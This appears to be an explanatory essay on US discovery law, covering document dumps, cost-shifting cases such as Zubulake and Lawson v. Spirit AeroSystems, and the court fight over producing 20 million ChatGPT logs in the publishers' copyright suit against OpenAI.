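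Youngevity had also marked every page for the other side's lawyers only, a label that a court order reserved for the most sensitive information. It said this was the only way to meet its deadlines. The label kept Wakaya's lawyers from showing the documents to their client, whose staff were probably best able to recognise an important email. Youngevity sent the second batch with the same label four days after the judge had discussed the first with both sides.

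### Why Youngevity lost

Youngevity argued that Wakaya's own requests were to blame for the size of the production. Some of them sought everything related to any defendant since January 2015, and the magistrate judge, Jill Burkhardt, agreed that requests like these would have produced a huge number of documents in any case. But Youngevity also produced documents that even these requests didn't cover, including parcel-tracking notices, messages from the ticket seller StubHub and a reminder to clean out the office refrigerator.

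Youngevity defended the refrigerator email as a document "related to" an opposing party, but Burkhardt noticed that the person copied on it was on Youngevity's own side. She wrote that the email would have been responsive, meaning covered by the request, if it had copied one of the defendants instead. She declined to consider whether the documents were relevant to the lawsuit and considered only whether Wakaya had asked for them.

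She ordered a new production for two main reasons. Youngevity had broken the agreement about the hit list, and that list might have led Wakaya to narrow its search terms. Youngevity had also treated every search hit as a responsive document, although someone still has to check whether each hit is responsive. She wrote that a party may not "bury responsive documents among millions of produced pages". She didn't find that Youngevity was trying to hide any particular document.

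Wakaya's claim under Rule 26(g), the rule that seems best suited to a document dump, failed because neither side had given the judge Youngevity's signed responses, although together they had filed more than 1,600 pages of arguments and exhibits. The motion succeeded under Rule 37(a). Burkhardt also found under Rule 37(b) that Youngevity had wilfully violated a court order, but this finding concerned the confidentiality label, since no order had limited the volume of documents.

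She offered Youngevity a choice. It could hand over the hit list, agree on better search terms, check the results and make a new production by 16 February 2018. Or it could hand over the missing 700,000 documents at once and pay for Wakaya to sort everything with technology-assisted review. Either way, it had to correct the labels, pay for the motion and reimburse Wakaya for trying to get the labels changed. It did not have to pay for the time Wakaya's lawyers had spent reading the productions to prepare for depositions or trial.

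### The second production

Youngevity sent its hit list the next day and chose to make a new production. According to *Youngevity International, Corp. v. Smith et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, 2019), the agreed search terms still matched 1,248,016 documents. After a software-assisted review, Youngevity produced about 274,774 documents, or 1.19 million pages. That was 72 percent fewer pages than before, even though it included material from the missing 700,000 documents. The new production arrived nearly five months after the general discovery deadline, and Wakaya had already asked the court in January to decide one of its counterclaims without a trial.

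Wakaya still asked the court to throw out Youngevity's claims and enter judgment for Wakaya, or at least to exclude some of Youngevity's evidence. It said that 80 percent of the first production and about 200,000 documents in the second were non-responsive. If both figures are right, the responsive share rose only from 20 to about 27 percent. Wakaya also claimed that 23,565 responsive documents from the first production were missing from the second.

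Burkhardt recommended against further sanctions. She thought that the first production had already been dealt with and that Youngevity had reasonably believed the second complied with her order. In her view, Wakaya should have raised its complaints with Youngevity first. She added that a disagreement about relevance did not justify sanctions, "particularly where the contention is that the produced documents are over-inclusive".

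Wakaya had attached several of the missing documents to its own court filings, with Youngevity's page numbers on them. Burkhardt took this as a sign that Youngevity hadn't tried to hide them. That is reasonable for documents Wakaya had evidently found, but a page number would also prove that Youngevity had disclosed a document Wakaya never found.

### Murphy v. Piper and the broad request

The plaintiffs in *Murphy v. Piper* sued the commissioner of Minnesota's Department of Human Services on behalf of themselves and others in a similar position. The two sides fought over discovery for more than a year. In 2017 the plaintiffs demanded documents going back to January 2009. The department objected that it would be an undue burden because the proposed search would find 70,561 documents, but it largely lost. In February 2018 it said it would produce documents in batches and finish by 30 April.

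According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2018), the department announced a "substantial production" on 30 April and delivered it on 8 May, 38 days before the deadline for deposing fact witnesses. It contained 169,476 documents, or 2,599,281 pages, which by the plaintiffs' count was 72 percent of everything they had received. Two days later, the department said it had overlooked the files of another twelve people.

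At 50 documents an hour, reading the May production would take about 3,390 hours. Eleven lawyers working eight hours a day, without a day off, would just about have finished by the deadline. The plaintiffs said they had expected only a few thousand more documents, because the department had estimated about 70,000 and already produced 71,680. Judge Becky Thorson replied that the estimate appeared to cover only email, and that the plaintiffs could have asked.

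The plaintiffs wanted to reopen depositions and to stop the department from using most of the new documents as evidence. Thorson refused both requests. The scheduling order set no deadline for most of the production, so the department hadn't clearly violated it. Nothing indicated that the department had mixed in irrelevant or unrequested material, and its cover letter described which requests various documents answered. She also declined to call the production a document dump. She thought the plaintiffs should learn to "be careful what you ask for", since they had "fought hard" for the longer period.

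| | *Youngevity v. Smith* | *Murphy v. Piper* |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in dispute | 4.2 million | 2.6 million |
| Requests | Very broad | Broad, going back to 2009 |
| Proof of unrequested material | Refrigerator and parcel emails | None |
| Guidance to the contents | None | Cover letter referring to requests |
| Broken agreement or order | Hit list and confidentiality order | None clearly broken |
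| Result | New production, expenses | No sanction |

Thorson blamed both sides. She thought the department should have given an earlier and clearer warning. But the plaintiffs had never asked to extend the deposition deadline, the obvious remedy for documents that arrived too late, and their failure to ask is a strong reason for the result.

She was less sympathetic to the plaintiffs on the question of harm. She wrote that they had not identified any document they needed to ask a witness about and had not reviewed the production by the hearing on 13 July. A party with too much to read can't easily identify what it missed, but the department had by then supplied a smaller version, without duplicates or anything from before 2016, so the plaintiffs could probably have found at least a few examples.

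The plaintiffs' own requests had become the department's best defence. They had won access to nine years of documents but ended up asking for about two and a half years' worth. In both lawsuits, the requesting party chose its search without knowing how many documents it would find, and only the other side could provide that count. A reliable count before the search terms become final would help prevent both excessive requests and excessive production.

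### When junk is what the request asked for

In May 2026, a court in Michigan took the reasoning about broad requests further in *Alex v. City of Ann Arbor*, where city employees sued after the city refused them religious exemptions from its COVID-19 vaccination policy. The employees complained that the city's production included newsletters advertising laptops and vacations. But one of their requests, according to *If "Junk" is Responsive to Your Request, You Can't Complaint About Getting "Junk"* (Berman, 2026), covered every document containing the word "COVID" that certain people had held since August 2021. The court accepted that much of what the city produced might be irrelevant, but the plaintiffs had to show that the documents were not responsive. The express instruction in their requests not to engage in a document dump did not help them.

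The two courts' rulings can be reconciled. Youngevity and Wakaya used search terms to find documents that might answer separate requests, so a document containing a term did not necessarily answer any of them. The Ann Arbor employees wrote the search term into the request itself, so any document containing it answered the request.

This could cause problems for a party with a limited number of requests. If the warehouse supervisor combines her requests to stay within Utah's caps and receives 12,000 documents, a judge who follows the Michigan court's reasoning would tell her that she received what she requested.

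Some judges test for relevance rather than responsiveness. In *Pincus Law Group v. MJ Connections*, decided in New York in April 2025, a law firm sued a consulting firm and produced over 12,000 unsearchable pages. The consultants called 90 percent of them irrelevant. The law firm replied that it had produced them for "full disclosure and transparency". Berman reports that the court could not see how résumés and Florida eviction notices were relevant to a contract dispute. It ordered a searchable production without such documents, reasoning that the discovery rules don't allow material of minimal relevance. The supervisor would have a better chance under this test, though a New York judge might still ask why her request was so broad.

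### What judges order

Judges ordered parties who dumped documents to sort them well before 2015. In *SEC v. Collins & Aikman* (2009), the Securities and Exchange Commission gave a defendant 1.7 million records containing 10.6 million pages (Nelson and Simek, *Data Dumps*, 2011). The agency said it kept no collection on the subjects he had asked about, and that he could search its databases as easily as the agency could. Shira Scheindlin, the New York judge who later criticised the 2015 amendments, rejected this argument and granted his motion to have the documents organised under his 54 requests (*Recent Decisions Limit "Usual Course" Production Under Rule 34*, 2009).

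Courts still usually order a new or better-labelled production. They less often make the producing party pay for the other side's review in these cases, but a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee approved that remedy in principle in *Raymond James & Associates, Inc. v. 50 North Front St. TN, LLC* (2020). He had ordered 50 North, a landlord, to search its email and produce what was responsive. 50 North removed the privileged messages and handed over the rest, about 800,000 pages. Raymond James said that 49 of the first hundred documents were completely irrelevant, including one about renovations to a tattoo parlour in Ohio, and 50 North didn't appear to dispute the count.

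50 North argued that "responsive" had meant responsive to the search terms, and that it was entitled to produce documents as it kept them. The judge doubted that the second argument could excuse a party from checking a large electronic collection, and his own orders had required a check anyway. He also rejected 50 North's complaint that Raymond James had insisted on broad search terms. Raymond James had hired temporary lawyers to read every document, and the judge agreed that 50 North should pay at least some of the bill. He left the amount open because 50 North said keyword searches would have been cheaper.

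In *Flynn v. Love*, a 2023 case in Nevada, the plaintiff Michael Flynn, who represented himself, offered the defendants access to 30 boxes of paper documents in a storage shed whose location he didn't specify. The judge ordered him to find and label the responsive ones. He then produced scanned files of up to 2,625 pages each, without adequate labels. Sidley reports that the judge gave him another 30 days, made him pay the defendants' legal fees for the motion and warned that further failures could lead to dismissal. She did not hold him in contempt.

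Sometimes the main problem is the format of a production rather than its volume. In *In re Concho Resources*, a securities fraud case decided in Texas in October 2025, an oil company exported a database into millions of pages of spreadsheets, which removed the links between data sets and the ability to run calculations. Sidley's *Notable Cases and Events in eDiscovery* (2026) recounts that the judge ordered the company to produce the relevant databases in their original form. He justified this by the proportionality factors, since billions of dollars were at stake and only the company had the data.

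A production can also contain too little surrounding material. In *Soqui v. England Logistics*, decided in Utah a month later, an employer produced more than 100 chat messages that contained a search term but left out the conversations around them, so most were impossible to understand. The judge ordered the employer to produce short conversations in full and, for longer ones, ten messages on either side of each responsive message. Much of that extra text would presumably be irrelevant by itself, so a rule that rewarded only the density of relevant material would have made this production worse.

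### Whether the orders deter anyone

A judge won't learn about a document dump unless the receiving party complains. Detecting one can take fairly little work. Raymond James had strong evidence after looking at the first hundred documents, although those were not a random sample. But detecting a dump doesn't reveal a memo buried in it.

A party must also complain promptly. Burkhardt's rules gave a party 30 days to raise a dispute, and Wakaya took more than seven weeks to tell her that Youngevity hadn't reviewed its first batch of documents. She considered the complaint anyway, partly because it overlapped with one that was on time. In Ann Arbor, the plaintiffs waited about eleven months after the production began to complain, and the retired judge who supervised discovery mentioned the delay when she ruled against them.

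Intent is hard to prove, since a party can usually give an innocent reason for not sorting its documents. Youngevity, for example, blamed its deadlines. A judge can order a new production or make a party pay for the motion without proof of intent. But without that proof, a party that buried a memo deliberately will often face the same order as one that was careless, and the order may cost it very little.

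The forklift company from the earlier example would pay $90,000 to review 45,000 emails. If it sends them all unread, it pays nothing unless a judge intervenes. Suppose the judge would then order it to do the review and pay $10,000 for the supervisor's motion, for a total of $100,000. If the probability of such an order is p, the expected cost of dumping is p × $100,000, which is less than $90,000 whenever p is below 90 percent. If the company puts p at 25 percent, reviewing is cheaper only if the order would cost it more than $360,000.

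Judges rarely have grounds to multiply the bill in this way. Burkhardt noted in 2019 that a compensatory award can't exceed the other side's actual losses. Having to pay for the other side's review, as in *Raymond James*, doesn't change the calculation much if that review costs about the same as the one the company skipped. The example leaves out the risk of losing the judge's patience, which matters to a company with other disputes in the same case, and whatever the company gains if the supervisor never finds the memo.

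Even a successful complaint can take too long to help much. In *Murphy*, Thorson ruled more than seven weeks after the deposition deadline. In *Raymond James*, the production was due in March 2019, and in August 2020 the parties still had to argue about the amount of the sanction. A plaintiff who needs the documents to question a witness next month gets little from an award of legal fees a year later.

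Nelson and Simek predicted in 2011 that sanctions for document dumps would "spike in the very near future". A count of reported orders could not show whether dumps became more or less common. The count could rise because of more dumps or more complaints about them, and it could fall because the sanctions worked or because parties settled their disputes privately. The cases also overrepresent dumps that somebody noticed and could afford to fight over.

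Lawyers may fear losing legal privilege more than they fear the fees. In *Felman Production v. Industrial Risk Insurers* (2010), the plaintiffs admitted that nearly 30 percent of their production was irrelevant. It also contained thousands of confidential lawyer-client messages. The judge held that the plaintiffs had forfeited privilege through their careless review, and Nelson and Simek mention that some of those messages were very useful to the other side. In February 2026, Wilson Aerospace lost its privilege claim over material from a hard drive it had produced to Boeing. Boeing found privileged documents in it within five days, and Sidley reports that some had privilege warnings on the first page.

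Here the receiving party has good reason to look for privileged documents and can easily search for them using words such as "attorney". The threat therefore gives a producing party a strong reason to check for privileged documents, but not to remove irrelevant ones. 50 North screened its email for privilege but still sent Raymond James the message about the tattoo parlour.

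## Cost-shifting from Zubulake to Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems

A judge can also change who pays for discovery without finding that anyone broke a rule. The producing party ordinarily pays for its own search, but a cost-shifting order makes the requesting party pay some or all of the bill. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 case in New York, a dismissed equities trader had to pay about $41,000, a quarter of the cost of restoring and searching her employer's backup tapes. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*, a 2020 case in Kansas, a retired chief executive had to pay his former company $754,029 for a document review he had insisted on. Such orders discourage broad requests without encouraging the producing party to hand over less.

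### One sentence in Oppenheimer

Under the Supreme Court's 1978 opinion in *Oppenheimer Fund v. Sanders*, the responding party pays for complying with discovery requests by default. The same sentence of the opinion allows that party to ask a judge for protection from "undue burden or expense", such as an order allowing the discovery only if the requesting party pays for it. The sentence doesn't explain when a burden is undue.

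Trial judges had to work that out for themselves. By 2003 the leading test was the eight-factor list from *Rowe Entertainment*, a 2002 New York ruling. Scheindlin (2003), in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC*, found that every reported opinion applying some version of the list had made the requesting party pay. She thought this undercut the Supreme Court's presumption, so she dropped or merged two factors, added the amount in controversy and the importance of the issues, and ranked the resulting seven by weight. Allman describes the ranking as a way to discourage cost-shifting.

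### Five tapes out of 94

UBS, a bank, dismissed Laura Zubulake in October 2001, two months after she filed a discrimination charge with a federal agency. She sued for sex discrimination and retaliation. UBS gave her about 100 pages of emails and said that was everything, but she had about 450 pages of her own, including emails that UBS should have produced. UBS had never searched its backup tapes. It said that restoring them would cost about $175,000, not including the cost of having lawyers review the contents.

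Scheindlin first asked how UBS stored the data. Its live servers and optical disks were easy to search, so she held that UBS must pay to produce the data on them. She was willing to consider cost-shifting only for the backup tapes, because each took about five days to restore.

Scheindlin then ordered UBS to restore five of the 94 tapes, chosen by Zubulake, at its own expense, so that she could see some results before deciding who should pay for the rest. Courts using the *Rowe* factors had been guessing whether a search would find anything, and they tended to hold it against plaintiffs who couldn't show in advance that it would.

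Zubulake chose the email of her supervisor, Matthew Chapin, from May to September 2001. The tapes held 8,344 emails, and 1,541 of them contained her name or initials. UBS judged about 600 of those responsive, and Zubulake called 68 highly relevant. In one, Chapin suggested to an employee how to word a complaint about Zubulake, and a few hours later the employee sent him a complaint in exactly those words. Chapin had testified that he had not solicited the complaint. He had labelled his email privileged although no lawyer was copied on it, and it survived only on a backup tape. Still, none of the 68 emails was direct evidence that he disliked Zubulake because she was a woman.

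By the time of Scheindlin's third opinion in *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg LLC* (2003), UBS had reduced its count of relevant tapes to 77. It had already restored five as a sample, and Scheindlin used them to estimate the cost of restoring the other 72.

| | Five sample tapes | 72 remaining tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring and searching | $11,524.63 | $165,954.67 |
| Review by lawyers and paralegals | $7,478.80 | $107,694.72 |
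| Total | $19,003.43 | $273,649.39 |
| Zubulake's share | $0 | $41,488.67 |

### How seven factors became 25 percent

| Factor, in rough order of weight | Scheindlin's finding |
|---|---|
| How closely the request targets relevant information | Against shifting. It covered five people and a little over two years. |
| Whether the information is available elsewhere | Slightly against. Hundreds of the emails existed only on tape. |
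| Cost compared with the amount in controversy | Against. Zubulake put her damages at $15.3 million to $19.2 million, and UBS put them at up to $1.265 million. |
| Cost compared with each party's resources | Against, though Zubulake might be able to pay something. |
| Each party's ability and incentive to control costs | Neutral |
| Importance of the issues at stake | Neutral. Discrimination matters, but such claims are common. |
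| Relative benefit to each party | For shifting. Zubulake had far more to gain. |

Only the least important factor favoured UBS, but Zubulake still had to pay a quarter of the cost. Scheindlin charged her a share because the search might not find anything decisive. UBS had to pay more than half because most factors favoured Zubulake, and charging her a large share might discourage people from bringing good claims. Scheindlin wrote that the exact figure was a matter of judgment and fairness, so neither side could have predicted 25 percent from the list of factors.

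Zubulake's 25 percent share covered only restoring and searching the tapes. UBS had to pay for all of the review, so her share of the whole estimate was about 15 percent. Scheindlin made UBS pay for review partly because it controlled the price. It had used a senior associate at $410 an hour, when a junior or temporary lawyer could have done the work for much less. She also compared the tapes to a locked safe. The parties might share the cost of opening it, but once it was open the usual rule applied to the papers inside.

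The sample probably made the remaining tapes seem more likely to hold relevant emails than they were. Scheindlin presumed that the 68 emails were reasonably representative of all 77 tapes, but Zubulake had naturally chosen tapes from the person she accused and the months around her complaint. A random sample would have given a less biased estimate of what the remaining tapes held, although it might well have missed the email about the complaint.

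### Four searches and three warnings

Larry Lawson retired as chief executive of Spirit, an aircraft parts manufacturer, in 2016, and agreed not to work for a competitor for two years. In early 2017 Elliott, a hedge fund, hired him to help replace directors of Arconic, which made smaller aircraft parts. Spirit said this broke the agreement and stopped paying him. He sued for between $39 million and $53 million, and much of the case depended on whether the two companies were in the same business.

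Lawson wanted Spirit to search the files of 69 people and their assistants. In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020), Angel Mitchell, the magistrate judge supervising discovery, recounts what happened over the following year. The percentages for the first three searches come from samples.

| Search | Documents found | Share responsive | Mitchell's next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019, four people's files | More than 320,000 | 15% | April: at most ten people, and a warning that she would start shifting costs at some point |
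| May 2019, ten people, 803 search terms | 304,272 | 7.8% | June: at most 25 terms, and a warning that he had chosen people Spirit didn't recommend at his own peril |
| July 2019, the same ten people, new terms | About 322,000 | 5.1% | September: a suggestion that any software-assisted review be at Lawson's expense |
| September 2019 to January 2020, full review | The same 322,000 | 3.3% | June 2020: Lawson pays |

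In April Mitchell had also set an unusual target, telling the parties to find search terms whose results would be at least 85 percent responsive. She accepted that they would lose some responsive documents. Lawson's lawyer said he was "fine with that". No sample was more than 15 percent responsive. Lawson's new terms in June still included "nacelle" and "nut", which match a great many documents at an aircraft parts company. Spirit's lawyers had complained at the April hearing that every document there is related to the business.

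Spirit warned Lawson in September that only about 5 percent of the 322,000 documents were likely to be responsive, but he wanted the review anyway. When Spirit proposed to stop after finding 65 percent of the responsive documents, he insisted on more, and Spirit eventually reached 85 percent. Lawson then asked for the remainder but refused to pay the estimated $40,000 cost. Mitchell took this as strong evidence that Lawson didn't think the documents were important.

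Spirit handed over 23,951 documents from the review, of which 9,128 (about 38 percent) were responsive. The rest were irrelevant documents attached to or grouped with responsive ones. Only 3.3 percent of the set that the production came from was responsive.

### Why Lawson had to pay

Lawson cited *Zubulake* to argue that a court could shift costs only for data that was hard to access, and Spirit's files were easy to access. Mitchell replied that courts no longer accepted this limit. Companies now relied much less on backup tapes, the 2015 amendments had confirmed judges' power to allocate expenses, and Scheindlin herself had later written that costs might shift for accessible data too. *Lawson* is much more important for ordinary litigation than *Zubulake*, since most of the data companies search today is accessible.

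Mitchell agreed that $600,000, the estimate at the time, was not unreasonable for a claim of this size. She decided against Lawson mainly because Spirit had already produced about 40,000 pages by interviewing employees and collecting the files they pointed to, and he couldn't explain what the review had added. She emphasised that the low percentages were not the reason.

One part of her reasoning is less convincing. She wrote that Spirit had every incentive to produce documents showing that it competed with Arconic, and had done so. But Lawson needed evidence that the two companies didn't compete, such as an email in which an executive dismissed the idea that Arconic was a rival. A collection assembled by Spirit was unlikely to include one, so it was sensible for Lawson to want to search executives' email, although he chose poor search terms.

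But Lawson's later filings support Mitchell. When Lawson asked the court to decide the case without a trial, he attached 95 exhibits, according to Mitchell's October order in *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc* (2020). One came from the review and concerned when Lawson had started to think about retiring.

In that order, Mitchell also set the award at $754,029.46, or about $83 for each responsive document. Spirit had asked for $791,700.21, and Lawson had said that no more than $330,000 was reasonable. Spirit had already paid roughly $150,000 for the earlier samples. In June, Mitchell had expected Spirit to bear about 20% of the overall expense and Lawson about 80%, but the final split was closer to 17% and 83%.

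Unlike Scheindlin, Mitchell made the requesting party pay for the lawyers' review as well as the searching. Lawson complained that Spirit's contractor was slow and expensive. Its reviewers had read 76,802 documents in 2,970.5 hours, about 26 an hour, and were mostly billed at $55 an hour. Lawson's own contractor said it could have done the job for $209,000, not including the privilege check. Mitchell found Spirit's costs reasonable because the documents were long and technical, and the reviewers were also checking for privileged and confidential material.

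Lawson appealed to the district judge, Eric Melgren, who could overturn the orders only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law. Melgren upheld the decision to shift costs (*Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc*, 2020). Lawson had pointed out that the review had found some useful evidence, but Melgren answered that a few useful documents didn't make the search proportionate. In October 2021, Melgren upheld the amount and added that no document from the review had been essential at trial (*Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc*, 2021).

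Lawson won that trial. The Tenth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Kansas, cites a ruling in his favour dated one day after Melgren upheld the bill. The ruling was worth about $45 million to him until the appeals court reversed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spirit AeroSystems Wins Reversal of $45 Million Award to Ex-CEO* (2023). The appeals court sided with Spirit again in April 2025, in a dispute about $31 million of stock awards (Mejdrich, 2025, *10th Circ. Backs Spirit Aero's $31M Clawback From Ex-CEO*). Lawson had still persuaded a trial judge without much help from the most expensive documents in the case.

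The parties also spent a great deal arguing about the bill. Mitchell awarded Spirit another $94,407.25 for preparing its applications, and *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc.* (D. Kan. 2022) added $45,304.50 for defending the award, bringing Lawson's total to $893,741.21. Spirit's side of that argument cost almost 19 percent as much as the review.

### Pricing the million documents

The company described earlier has a million documents, 1,000 of them relevant, and reviewers who read 50 an hour. At $55 an hour, the rate most of the reviewers in *Lawson* charged, sorting the million would cost $1.1 million. At the *Lawson* reviewers' actual pace of 26 an hour, it would cost about twice that. If a narrower request covered only 10,000 documents, 800 of them relevant, sorting those at 50 an hour would cost $11,000. Finding the other 200 relevant documents would therefore cost another $1,089,000,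 or $5,445 each.

If the company pays for the search, the other side will make the broad request even if it values those 200 documents at only a few thousand dollars in total. *An Economic Model of Legal Discovery* (Cooter and Rubinfeld, 1994) analyses this incentive, which arises because one party decides how much to ask for and the other bears most of the cost. The requesting party can also benefit from a request just because it is expensive to answer, since the company may pay to settle rather than do the search.

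Whether the company sorts the documents or sends everything also depends on who pays. The table shows who would pay for the broad request under three rules. Under the third, the requesting party pays for the search its request requires, and the producing party pays for the time the other side spends reading irrelevant documents.

| Rule | Company sorts: company pays | Company sorts: requesting party pays | Company sends everything: company pays | Company sends everything: requesting party pays |
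|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer pays | $1,100,000 | $1,100 | $0 | $1,100,000 |
| Requester pays | $0 | $1,101,100 | $0 | $1,100,000 |
| Each pays for the burden it causes | $0 | $1,101,100 | $1,098,900 | $1,100 |

Under the first rule, the company saves $1.1 million by not sorting. Under the second, it pays nothing either way. It no longer needs a document dump to save money, but a company that wants to bury a memo can still send everything at no cost to itself. It also has little reason to keep the price of sorting down. (Spirit had some reason, because it couldn't be sure that Mitchell would reimburse it.)

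In theory, the third rule gives both sides the right incentive. A requesting party that expects to pay $1.1 million for the broad search will probably choose the narrow one, which costs it $11,880 including the reading. A company that dumps a million documents has to pay for nearly all the time spent reading them.

A judge would have to decide which documents were irrelevant and what a reasonable reader would charge. The dispute over Spirit's bill suggests how expensive that could be, and it concerned only one side's costs. The company would also argue, as the city of Ann Arbor did, that the request covered everything it sent. Perhaps for these reasons, US courts have adopted only half of the rule. They sometimes make a requesting party pay for an excessive search, although lawyers report that this is rare. They make a producing party pay for its opponent's reading only as a sanction, as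 in *Raymond James*.

To control the cost another way, Lawson offered to take all 322,000 documents on a lawyers-only basis, run the review himself, return the responsive ones and destroy the rest. Spirit refused, and Mitchell agreed that it had good reasons. About 95 percent of the documents were irrelevant, and some were privileged or contained customers' secrets. Spirit had also started the review four days earlier. Her answer makes sense, but it left Lawson paying for a search whose cost he couldn't control. Scheindlin had tried to avoid that problem by making UBS pay for its own lawyers.

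### Litigants who can't pay

Under a strict requester-pays rule, the warehouse supervisor would have to pay $9,000 for the narrowed search of her managers' email. The emails are worth $12,000 to her in the earlier example, so the search is worth making. But she has just lost her job, and she can't know beforehand what the emails contain. Meanwhile, a wealthy plaintiff could pay for a search worth very little. Scheindlin warned that frequent cost-shifting would have "the effect of crippling discovery in discrimination and retaliation cases", where the employer has most of the evidence. Cost-shifting could also reward a company for storing its records in a form that is expensive to search.

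*Lawson* is a poor test of this objection. Elliott had paid Lawson more than $26 million to make up for what Spirit withheld, and it was funding his lawsuit. When he refused to spend $40,000 on the remaining documents, Mitchell could reasonably infer that he didn't value them. A judge couldn't draw the same inference if the supervisor refused to spend $9,000, because she might not have the money.

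Charging for discovery may discourage too much of it, even among parties who can pay. *The Law and Economics of Proportionality in Discovery* (Gelbach and Kobayashi, 2016) examines how discovery's costs and benefits to one party can differ from its costs and benefits to everyone. If the supervisor's evidence makes other employers take complaints about forklifts more seriously, she receives none of that benefit and won't count it when deciding which discovery to pay for. How much that benefit should count is partly a question of values, so no payment rule can settle it.

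Supporters of cost-shifting can reply that it doesn't have to start with the first dollar. Cooter and Rubinfeld proposed that the producing party pay up to some point and the requesting party pay after that. Mitchell's order had roughly this effect, since Spirit paid for the samples and Lawson for the full review. Grimm's *Are We Insane?* draws on nearly 200 federal decisions to list judges' methods for keeping discovery proportionate, including capping discovery according to the likely recovery.

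If the threshold required the producing party to pay up to 2 percent of the amount in controversy, the supervisor would get $3,000 of searching, a third of what she needs, while Lawson would get at least $780,000, enough to cover his entire review. A flat allowance of $10,000 would cover her whole search and make hardly any difference to him. Anyone worried about poorer litigants should therefore prefer the flat allowance, although it would help less in a small case where the company's files were unusually hard to search.

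Sampling gives the requesting party some idea of what a search would find before it pays for one. Zubulake saw 600 emails before she had to pay for any search. In *Lawson*, the July sample predicted that 5.1 percent of the documents would be responsive and the full review found 3.3 percent, close enough for deciding whether to continue. But sampling can be expensive. Spirit spent about $139,000 on its three samples, almost as much as the supervisor's whole claim. A low percentage is also little evidence of whether one of the unread documents would decide the case.

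A judge can also consider what each party can afford, as Scheindlin did, but this protection is uncertain. Mitchell treated the parties' resources as neutral, and Allman describes a 2016 California ruling, *Salazar v. McDonald's*, in which the court considered them essentially irrelevant. Plaintiffs may also have to reveal who is funding them, as the argument over Elliott illustrates.

These safeguards all concern the cost of searching. Even if a judge exempts the supervisor from paying for the search, the company may still send her all 45,000 emails unsorted. At $100 an hour, reading them would cost her $90,000, ten times what she would have paid for the narrowed search under the requester-pays rule.

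## The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs and who filters the evidence

In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, a group of news publishers asked for 20 million ChatGPT conversations, although they estimated that very few contained their articles. Parties in litigation usually complain about receiving too many documents. OpenAI wanted to search the conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones. Each side wanted to do the filtering, because whoever filters the evidence decides what the other side sees. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce them all, and a district judge upheld her order in January 2026.

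### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers, including the Daily News, later brought similar claims. The publishers allege that OpenAI trained its models on millions of their articles and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces the articles for users. OpenAI's defence is fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. In May 2024 the publishers requested the logs "related to" their content. These logs record what users typed and what ChatGPT answered.

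OpenAI replied that it couldn't readily search the logs. According to its first objection to the district judge (OpenAI, 2025), it compresses old conversations for storage, after which only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every conversation that mentioned the Times, it would have to decompress billions of them, so the two sides agreed to work from a sample.

In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", according to the National Law Review. The publishers then asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. The Decoder reports that the Times wanted to show systematic copying and trends over time. It also reports that a computer scientist cited by OpenAI considered 20 million statistically valid. The publishers eventually accepted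 20 million. In August they chose the conversations from a list of dates and similar details, and OpenAI began decompressing them and removing identifying information.

In October the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to handing over the whole sample. OpenAI refused, saying it had agreed only to create a searchable sample. The publishers accused it of going back on its word.

### The case for each side's filter

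OpenAI (2025) described its alternative in an updated objection that December. It would find relevant conversations using search terms and n-gram matching, which detects runs of consecutive words that also appear in an article, and produce the matches. For the rest, it would provide only the output of classifiers, programs that sort conversations by type of use, so that the publishers could learn how people use ChatGPT without reading the chats.

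The low share of relevant logs supports this proposal. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were relevant to their claims of copying. In the earlier illustration, 0.1 percent of the million documents produced were relevant, a share at least 16 times as high. OpenAI also pointed out that the publishers had requested only logs related to their content, and that both sides had already used search terms and n-gram matching elsewhere in the case.

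The publishers have the text of their own articles, and their experts can search the sample for it with software, so they didn't need to read all 20 million conversations. Reading them would take 400,000 hours at 50 conversations an hour.

The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking, which is a weak objection because parties exchange search terms all the time. A better argument for letting them search is that the results depend on how the filter is set. If the software requires a run of 50 matching words, it will miss a copied passage of 30 words, and it may miss a close paraphrase at any setting. OpenAI would benefit from a strict setting, and the publishers couldn't see what the filter had left out. The publishers would benefit from a looser setting if they ran the search, but OpenAI has all the logs and could challenge any match it thought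 was wrong.

A court could also let the producing party filter the logs and then check a sample of what it rejected. Suppose the 20 million logs include 1,200 relevant conversations and OpenAI's filter misses half of them. The publishers would have to examine about 100,000 randomly chosen rejects to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of the missing 600. That is a lot of private conversations, but only half a percent of the logs.

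### What the two judges decided

In *Order*, a two-page ruling dated 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang directed OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, whether or not it had previously agreed to. She wrote that OpenAI had not explained why its removal of identifying details and the court's existing confidentiality order didn't protect users well enough. She also cited *Concord v. Anthropic*, a California case in which the judge had ordered the AI company Anthropic to hand over an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI (2025) answered in a letter that it had cited *Concord* only on sample size, and argued elsewhere that Anthropic had volunteered to produce the records.

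OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), it argued that courts don't let people who sue Google "dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users". The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the publishers call themselves in court, replied that privacy was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

Wang's second ruling, on 3 December, dealt more fully with relevance and proportionality. She held that conversations reproducing the publishers' articles were relevant to their claims, and that the others were relevant to OpenAI's defence. The second holding seems the strongest part of her reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that its defence depended partly on how much people use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' work. If it meant to rely on millions of harmless conversations, the publishers had good reason to want to examine them rather than trust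 OpenAI's classifiers.

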